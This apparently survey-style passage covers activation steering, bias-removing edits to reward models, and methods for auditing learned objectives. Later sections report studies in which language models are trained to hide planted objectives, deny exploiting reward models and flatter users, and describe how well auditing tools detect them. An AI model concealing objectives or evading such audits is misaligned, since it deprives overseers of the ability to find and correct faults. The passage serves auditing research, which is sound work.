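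Subtracting average activations is a common way to steer a network, but it can fail. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained an agent on a small grid with two routes to the goal. It took the top route with a probability of 0.43. They averaged the activations from runs along each route and added the difference, but the probability was still only 0.41. At the fork, the network receives the same observation whichever way the agent is about to go, so its activations are the same too. They differ only after the agent has moved, and the difference reflects where it has ended up.

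Their own method weights each action by the reward that followed it:

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a|o)

G is the return from that step under a new reward for taking the preferred route, and b is a baseline that reduces noise. The gradient is the direction to move the activations h to make action a more likely, given the observation o. Adding v raised the probability of the top route to 0.82, while retraining the network's weights instead raised it to 0.86. The method worked about as well with a single recorded run along each route. It needs examples of what follows each choice because G at the fork includes the new reward, which comes later.

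Poupart and colleagues also made three vectors for a chess network, each from 40 puzzles about one tactic (forks, pins or skewers). Each vector alone raised the log probability of the correct move in its own kind of puzzle by about 0.40 on average. All three together raised it by 0.80. The researchers take this as a sign that the objectives combine well. It also suggests that the vectors weren't very specific, because a vector that affected only pins wouldn't have helped with forks.

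*Policy Gradient Steering* adds the same vector in every state. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) instead uses PPO to train a second policy, which adjusts its edits to the first policy's activations as the robots and their surroundings change. Both methods can redirect an agent without retraining it, but they learn their edits from a new reward rather than finding and changing a reward inside the agent.

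### The geometry of removing a direction

Reward models allow the more direct edit described in the previous section. The head applies weights w to the last layer's activations h. If v is the direction in h that represents an unwanted quality such as length, we can remove the part of w that lies along v.

Suppose the last layer has only two activations. Correct answers differ from wrong ones along c = (1, 0), and long answers differ from short ones along v = (0.6, 0.8). Both are unit vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The table shows the reward for one unit of each quality.

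| Head | w | Reward for correctness | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Length direction removed | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chosen to keep correctness | (2, −1.5) | 2 | 0 |

Removing the length direction also takes away 1.2 of the 2 points for correctness. In general, removing a direction v changes the reward for a direction c by −(w·v)(c·v). The reward for c doesn't change if the two directions are at right angles, and it disappears if they are the same.

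The last row shows that this loss can be avoided. Whenever the directions differ, some head gives no reward for length and full reward for correctness. But finding that head requires knowing the direction for correctness too, and using it becomes impractical as the directions get closer. With a cosine of 0.99, the second weight would have to be about −14, so small errors in that activation would cause large errors in the score.

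The overlap may come from the network itself or from how researchers estimate v. If the long answers in their examples are also better on average, v will partly encode quality.

### Biases that a linear edit can remove

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of edit on five reward models. They call it mechanistic reward shaping, which is unrelated to potential-based shaping. They removed directions from the activations just before the head, which has the same effect on the score as removing them from w. To find the direction for uncertainty, for example, they compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with direct versions of the same answers.

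They sort biases by whether this edit works. Three kinds respond to it:

- **Length.** An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, even when they were correct. The edit reduced both problems. On a different set of answers, it cut the older model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07.
- **Uncertainty.** All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. The edit weakened this preference in every model.
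- **Position.** The models favoured certain places in a list of options. The edit substantially reduced this in three of them.

None of these edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than 0.8 percentage points.

On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. The edit couldn't reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing some other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful information, as when the cosine is close to 1 in the example above. The result also depends on the examples they used to find the direction, so a better edit might reduce a bias that this one can't.

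The same edit can help one model and harm another. In one experiment, each answer carried a label of low, medium or high confidence. The experiment measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether the model could identify the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, those directions probably carried information about whether the answer was right.

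### Removing features instead

A sparse autoencoder might isolate an unwanted quality more cleanly than an average difference does. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used one to reduce reward models' preference for formatting such as bold type and headings:

1. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one formatted and one plain.
2. They ran a reward model on these pairs and looked for autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. Most were in the second to fourth layers.
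3. They set the top ten features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest, and let the reward model finish scoring.

They tested six reward models on RM-Bench. Compared with the wrong answer, the correct answer has better formatting in the Easy comparisons, the same formatting in the Normal ones, and worse formatting in the Hard ones. The table gives the average accuracy across the six models. The last row is for a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations.

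| Method | Easy (per cent) | Normal (per cent) | Hard (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| *SteerRM* | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

The edit in *SteerRM* improved performance on Hard comparisons by 7.3 points and reduced it by 5.1 on Easy ones, where formatting had been a helpful clue. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to about 30, so most of the sensitivity to style remained.

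Sun and colleagues argue that the simpler edit failed because the average difference mixes formatting with quality. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The simpler edit subtracts the same vector from every answer, including plain ones, at several layers, so it may have failed simply because it pushed the activations far outside their normal range. Removing the direction, as in the two-dimensional example, would have been a better comparison.

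The same feature can also have different functions in different reward models. Removing the features identified in one model from another, Tulu, raised Tulu's Hard accuracy by 28.4 points but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent.

### Tests that favour overcorrection

A high score on Hard comparisons doesn't necessarily mean that an edit has removed a bias. The formatted answer is always wrong in these comparisons, so a model that penalises formatting will do better than one that ignores it. In one of the six models, the simpler edit raised Hard accuracy to 81.5 per cent, but Easy accuracy fell to 20.8 per cent.

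The same problem affects another method. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected pairs in which a reward model preferred a deceptive answer to a good one. Some of the deceptive answers cited false authorities, for example, and others left out necessary caveats. The researchers found a direction for each of the three or four kinds that the model handled worst, and edited the head:

w′ = w − αPw

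Here P is a matrix that extracts the part of w lying in the span of those directions. Setting α to 1 removes that part, and a larger α reverses its sign. The researchers chose α separately for each of eight models, and every value was between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited heads penalise whatever these directions represent.

Accuracy on the targeted kinds of deception rose by an average of 21.1 points. But the deceptive answer is the worse one in every test pair, so this test can't detect overcorrection. Other results were mixed. In one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 31.8 to 64.3 per cent on hard chat comparisons but fell from 36.2 to 28.9 per cent on hard mathematics comparisons.

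### Training a language model on the edited reward

The results in *SteerRM* and the main results in *HARVE* come only from rescoring existing answers. Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers per mathematics question, their length edit raised accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. They didn't train a language model on the edited scores.

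Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, did. Their method covers qualities such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. A sparse autoencoder learns one feature for each quality, with help from answers rewritten to have more or less of it. If zₐ is the strength of the feature for quality a, the method finds the direction

Cₐ = Cov(h, zₐ)

and removes some or all of it from w. Removing all of it makes the covariance between the score and the feature zero on the data used to find Cₐ. Like v above, Cₐ may include some quality, so the researchers limit how much accuracy an edit may cost on ordinary preference data. For each new dataset, the method chooses which edits to combine from the answers and their original scores, without knowing which answers people prefer.

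Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. The 18.0-point gain was on a test where style and preference conflict, and it raised accuracy from 32.8 to only 50.8 per cent, which is about chance.

The researchers then used GRPO to train two language models with one of the reward models, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers.

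| Language model | Training reward | Words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

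This is the best evidence here that editing a reward model's head can change what a language model learns. However, the experiment used RM-Mistral-7B, which had gained more than any other reward model on two of the three tests of bias, so the others might show smaller effects.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Even a clean edit to a learned objective can have side effects once a language model trains on the edited objective. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppressing one bias can push training towards others correlated with it.

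In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score, which changed the reward without editing the reward model. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average. The language model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

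A simplified version of their mathematics shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence vary among a language model's answers with a standard deviation of 1 each and a correlation of −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward model gives 1 point for each unit of either. If both follow normal distributions, the standard form of training, which keeps the language model close to its starting point, shifts their averages in proportion to

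- length: (reward for length) − 0.5 × (reward for confidence)
- confidence: (reward for confidence) − 0.5 × (reward for length)

With both rewards in place, each average rises by 0.5. If we remove the reward for length, average length falls by 0.5 instead, and average confidence rises by 1. The edit is perfect in that it leaves the reward for confidence unchanged, but confidence still rises further because the reward for length had been holding it down. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, accuracy falls too.

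Lamparth and colleagues describe this as redirected pressure, but in the example nothing adds to the reward for confidence. Confidence may have risen in their experiment without such a reward, because shorter answers leave less room for hedging. They could test this by training with the length penalty but replacing the reward model's score with a constant. If confidence rose just as much, the reward model's preferences would have little to do with it. The penalty may also have been too strong for this reward model, which Fein and colleagues had found already penalised long mathematics answers.

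The effect of an edit depends on which qualities occur together in the language model's answers, which may differ from the answers used to test the reward model. Independently of this experiment, Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same edited reward can remove a bias when training starts from one language model and replace it with another bias when training starts from a different one, even though every score on the test answers is identical. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none had reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve had measured an improvement in a language model's answers without tracking other biases that might have grown. The main training results for *BIASREDUCER* track length and sycophancy but not confidence, so a rise in confidence like the one on TriviaQA would have shown up only if it had lowered the judge's quality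 ratings.

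## What can an audit learn about an agent's objective?

The edits in the previous section began with a known fault, such as a preference for long answers, but an auditor usually has to find the fault first. The auditor uses a trained system's weights, its behaviour or both to work out what the system favours and predict what it will do when circumstances change.

An agent can behave well even when it has learned the wrong objective. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so nothing looks wrong. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

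### Wrong beliefs and unwanted preferences

An agent that makes a bad move may have misread its situation, may prefer the wrong outcome, or may fail to act on information it has. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these causes in gpt-oss-20b, an open language model. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it received the whole map as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose a direction. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions, and also made the model choose without reasoning first.

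They estimated the model's beliefs and values in different ways:

- **Beliefs.** Probes on the activations predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, these predictions give each possible state s a probability q(s).
- **Values.** Inverse reinforcement learning assigned each state a value g, chosen to make the model's actual moves as likely as possible. It assumed that the probability of a move is proportional to exp(g) for the state the move leads to.

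Let g(s,a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s. The researchers measured two kinds of loss:

R = max over a′ of E[g(s,a′)] − E[g(s,a)]

I = E[max over a′ of g(s,a′)] − max over a′ of E[g(s,a′)]

a is the action the model chose, and E averages over states with probabilities q(s). The belief-action gap R is how much worse the chosen action is than the best single action under the same beliefs. The term I is how much the agent would gain by learning its exact state before choosing. The sum of R and I is the total expected regret.

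Suppose the agent is 60 per cent likely to be in a cell where moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0, and 40 per cent likely to be in a cell where these values are reversed. It moves right, which is worth 0.4 on average. Moving left would be worth 0.6, and an agent that knew its cell could always get 1. So R is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, I is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the total regret is 0.6.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
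|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, the model's actions were more consistent with the beliefs that probes decoded from it, even though those beliefs had become less precise. In states new to the probes, the share of positions they identified exactly fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning didn't improve consistency simply by giving the model a more precise representation of the map.

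R is only as reliable as the inferred values. These predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. Random guessing among the four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time. If the inferred values are wrong, a sensible move can look like a failure by the model to act on its values. Part of the fall in R may therefore come from the inferred values fitting the model's moves better after reasoning.

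Separating belief from value also depends on several assumptions. The method uses the true dynamics to work out where each move leads, so if the agent walks into a wall because it incorrectly predicts that the way is open, the method treats this as a choice to stay put. The method also fits the values using the agent's true state, so it can mistake confusion about position for a preference. Without assumptions like these, the auditor faces the joint ambiguity of reward and dynamics described earlier.

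The model may not share the probes' uncertainty. In 15 states, the model answered every direct question about neighbouring walls correctly, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73 to 100 per cent, depending on the direction and on whether the model had reasoned. Separate questions can prompt the model to work out something it hadn't used, but they also provide the most direct examples of the model failing to act on available information. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though it could correctly report that the way was blocked.

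The choice of training labels also affects what an audit finds. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the same activations but fitted values to the best possible moves instead of the model's own. Accuracy on new examples rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. An auditor who used those labels might conclude that the model strongly favoured the goal, although its own choices were much less consistent.

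A probe could predict how decided the model was from the activations at its last few reasoning tokens. But adding a direction associated with a particular action to the activations produced that action only 3.6 per cent of the time, the same as a random direction. Adding a sentence that called the model's second choice correct was far more effective, switching the preferred action in every case where the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

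### Inspecting a learned reward function

When the reward function is a separate network, an auditor can examine it directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to reproduce known rewards, then looked for the rules the networks had learned.

In one small grid, the goal appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The network received images from before and after each move. A saliency map suggested that its output depended mainly on the second image. This was odd because the agent hides the goal by covering it, so the first image is needed to locate the goal and apply the true reward rule.

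The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with altered images. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, and close to 0 when they added a second goal and the agent covered one of the two.

Yet the wrong rule still trained good agents in a grid with two goals. Reaching a goal now earned about 0 instead of 1, but every other move earned slightly less than 0, so reaching a goal was still best. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

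Something similar happened in the Atari game Seaquest. The learned reward relied mostly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. An agent trained on this reward scored 712 with the display and 540 without it. But an agent trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, falling from 1,746 to 934. Removing the display therefore did not make the first agent do worse relative to the second.

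Saliency maps can reveal a faulty rule without showing whether it will cause bad behaviour. They mark every change in output as important, but some large changes, such as doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping, leave the best policy unchanged.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, removes these harmless differences before comparing two reward functions. It first replaces each reward R with a standardised version:

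C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

E averages over a random action A and two random states, S and S′, drawn independently. To see why shaping disappears, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds these amounts to the four terms, in order:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γm
- γm − γ²m

They sum to zero. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) describes this geometrically. If both standardised rewards are scaled to length 1, the EPIC distance is half the distance between them.

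Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, even under new dynamics. The proof requires that the sample cover the transitions the resulting agents would make. They tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to get round a wall, then moved the wall. The distances below are measured from the true reward, using transitions from an agent that moved at random.

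| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Return in original maze | Return in new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

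The method that inferred the last two rewards also trained an agent alongside each one, and those agents scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. Both rewards failed when new agents trained on them from scratch, but an auditor who watched only the first two agents would have seen nothing wrong with the rewards.

EPIC can miss differences too. One test used a reward designed to match the true one except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on the random agent's transitions, because that agent rarely reached the spot. An agent trained on this reward scored −30.4. Adding transitions from an expert, which got around the wall more often, raised the distance to 0.40.

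An auditor rarely has the true reward to compare a learned reward against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, since a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be right. But if the methods learn from the same flawed preference data, they may all make the same mistake.

### Transitions that can't occur

EPIC's standardising step pairs states at random, so it may evaluate the reward for a transition in which a robot jumps across a room in a single step. A learned reward function was never trained on such transitions, so its output for them may be meaningless.

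Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated a flaw in EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions, using a game where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. They built a reward that equalled a shaped version of the true one for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones. An agent trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was nevertheless 0.64, close to the 0.71 between unrelated rewards.

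Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to choose the transitions:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels out, and DARD gives the noisy reward a distance of 0. The last term can still pair states that aren't one step apart, but those states are usually close together.

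On Reacher, the simulated arm from earlier, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It placed the reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from reward labels (distances of 0.165 and 0.182), although agents trained on them scored 32.8 and 82.3, respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, but an auditor would have little reason to expect such a large difference in performance from such a small gap. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions earn similar rewards, because noise then dominates the comparison.

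DARD assumes the dynamics will stay roughly the same. If impossible transitions might become possible, such as when a robot moves to a new building, EPIC's large distance for the noisy reward is a justified warning. The auditor therefore has to decide which changes are plausible before choosing a measure.

### Finding a planted objective

Most language models have no separate reward function to inspect. To test auditing methods on them, researchers plant an objective and see whether auditors can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how they gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to hide these beliefs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams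 discovered that the model was trying to score well with these imaginary reward models.

Asking the model directly is unreliable. *Split Personality Training* (2026) questioned an open replication of the model, made from Llama 3.3 70B, and the replication never admitted to exploiting reward models. Confessions are also unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary version of Llama answered 22 yes-or-no questions and falsely confessed on four of them, including one about having a hidden objective.

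Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent found the planted objective 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The most useful tools were interpretability methods and a search through the model's training data. The researchers had used this test while developing the agents, which may have inflated the results.

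In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. According to an online summary of the paper, models trained on documents confessed in response to more than half of the test prompts before they were trained not to, and in response to under 2 per cent after the stronger method.

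An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts when the auditor used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a helper model write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continued without the usual chat format. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training.

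Tools that used the models' activations helped in the easiest group, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made the auditor slightly worse on models with stronger concealment training. *Pando* (2026) found that questioning a model worked at least as well as any internal tool when the model explained its decisions honestly. Some internal tools did better when its explanations were missing or misleading.

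These success rates mostly measure how well auditors detect behaviour. Several of the 14 targets, such as flattering the user or becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, needn't reflect an objective. An auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters people still doesn't know whether it would do so if flattery conflicted with its other tendencies. An audit's result may also depend on how the auditor was briefed, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that automated audits can be sensitive to their starting context.

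### Why a planted objective may be easier to find

Planting an objective usually involves briefly training a model on one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can leave traces in the model's activations even on unrelated text. For each of 33 such models, they averaged how its activations on the first five tokens of random web pages differed from those of the original model, then converted the average difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary".

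An AI auditor given this information and text generated by adding the difference back to the activations identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An auditor that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions.

This probably happens because every training example shares a subject, so the model can predict the examples better by always shifting its activations towards that subject. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the training meant the auditor could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An objective that developed gradually during varied training might not leave a trace either, and the auditor might have no earlier model without the objective for comparison.

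Some tests also use knowledge of the objective that an auditor may not have. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), the feature for a planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking came from comparing text in which the objective appeared with text in which it didn't. An auditor who doesn't know the objective wouldn't know which texts to compare.

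Planting an objective can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) with the logit lens, which converts activations into words using the model's output layer. The lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Training that damages a model may therefore make some tools look worse than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it's unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

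A planted objective also has a short description because somebody wrote it, but an objective that arises naturally in training may not have one. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the wall while the actor moved right, so no single goal described both.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts an outcome from activations | The activations carry information about the outcome | Whether the system uses the information or favours the outcome |
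| Removing an activation changes the agent's choice | The choice depends on something the activation carries | Whether that is a preference, a fact about the world or a skill |
| A reward recovered from behaviour explains past choices | The choices fit this reward, given the assumed dynamics and beliefs | Whether another reward fits equally well but predicts different choices elsewhere |
| The agent makes a predicted choice under new dynamics | The choice counts against rewards that predicted something else | Whether the remaining rewards would differ in another situation |

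The last kind of evidence tests a prediction most directly, but the test needs careful design. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, the auditor can block the way to A and see where the agent goes. If it goes to C, it may prefer C to B, or it may not have registered that A is blocked and reached C only because C lies on the old route. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can put B and C on separate paths away from that route, or use a probe to check whether the agent's activations reflect the blockage.

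Even a clean result shows only that the agent prefers C to B, not by how much. To measure that, the auditor could offer a choice between C for certain and a gamble that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. If the agent starts choosing the gamble when p reaches 0.3, C's value is 30 per cent of the way from B's to A's. This assumes that the agent knows the odds and maximises expected reward. If the agent overestimates its chance of reaching A, it will switch too early, and the auditor will underestimate how much it values C.
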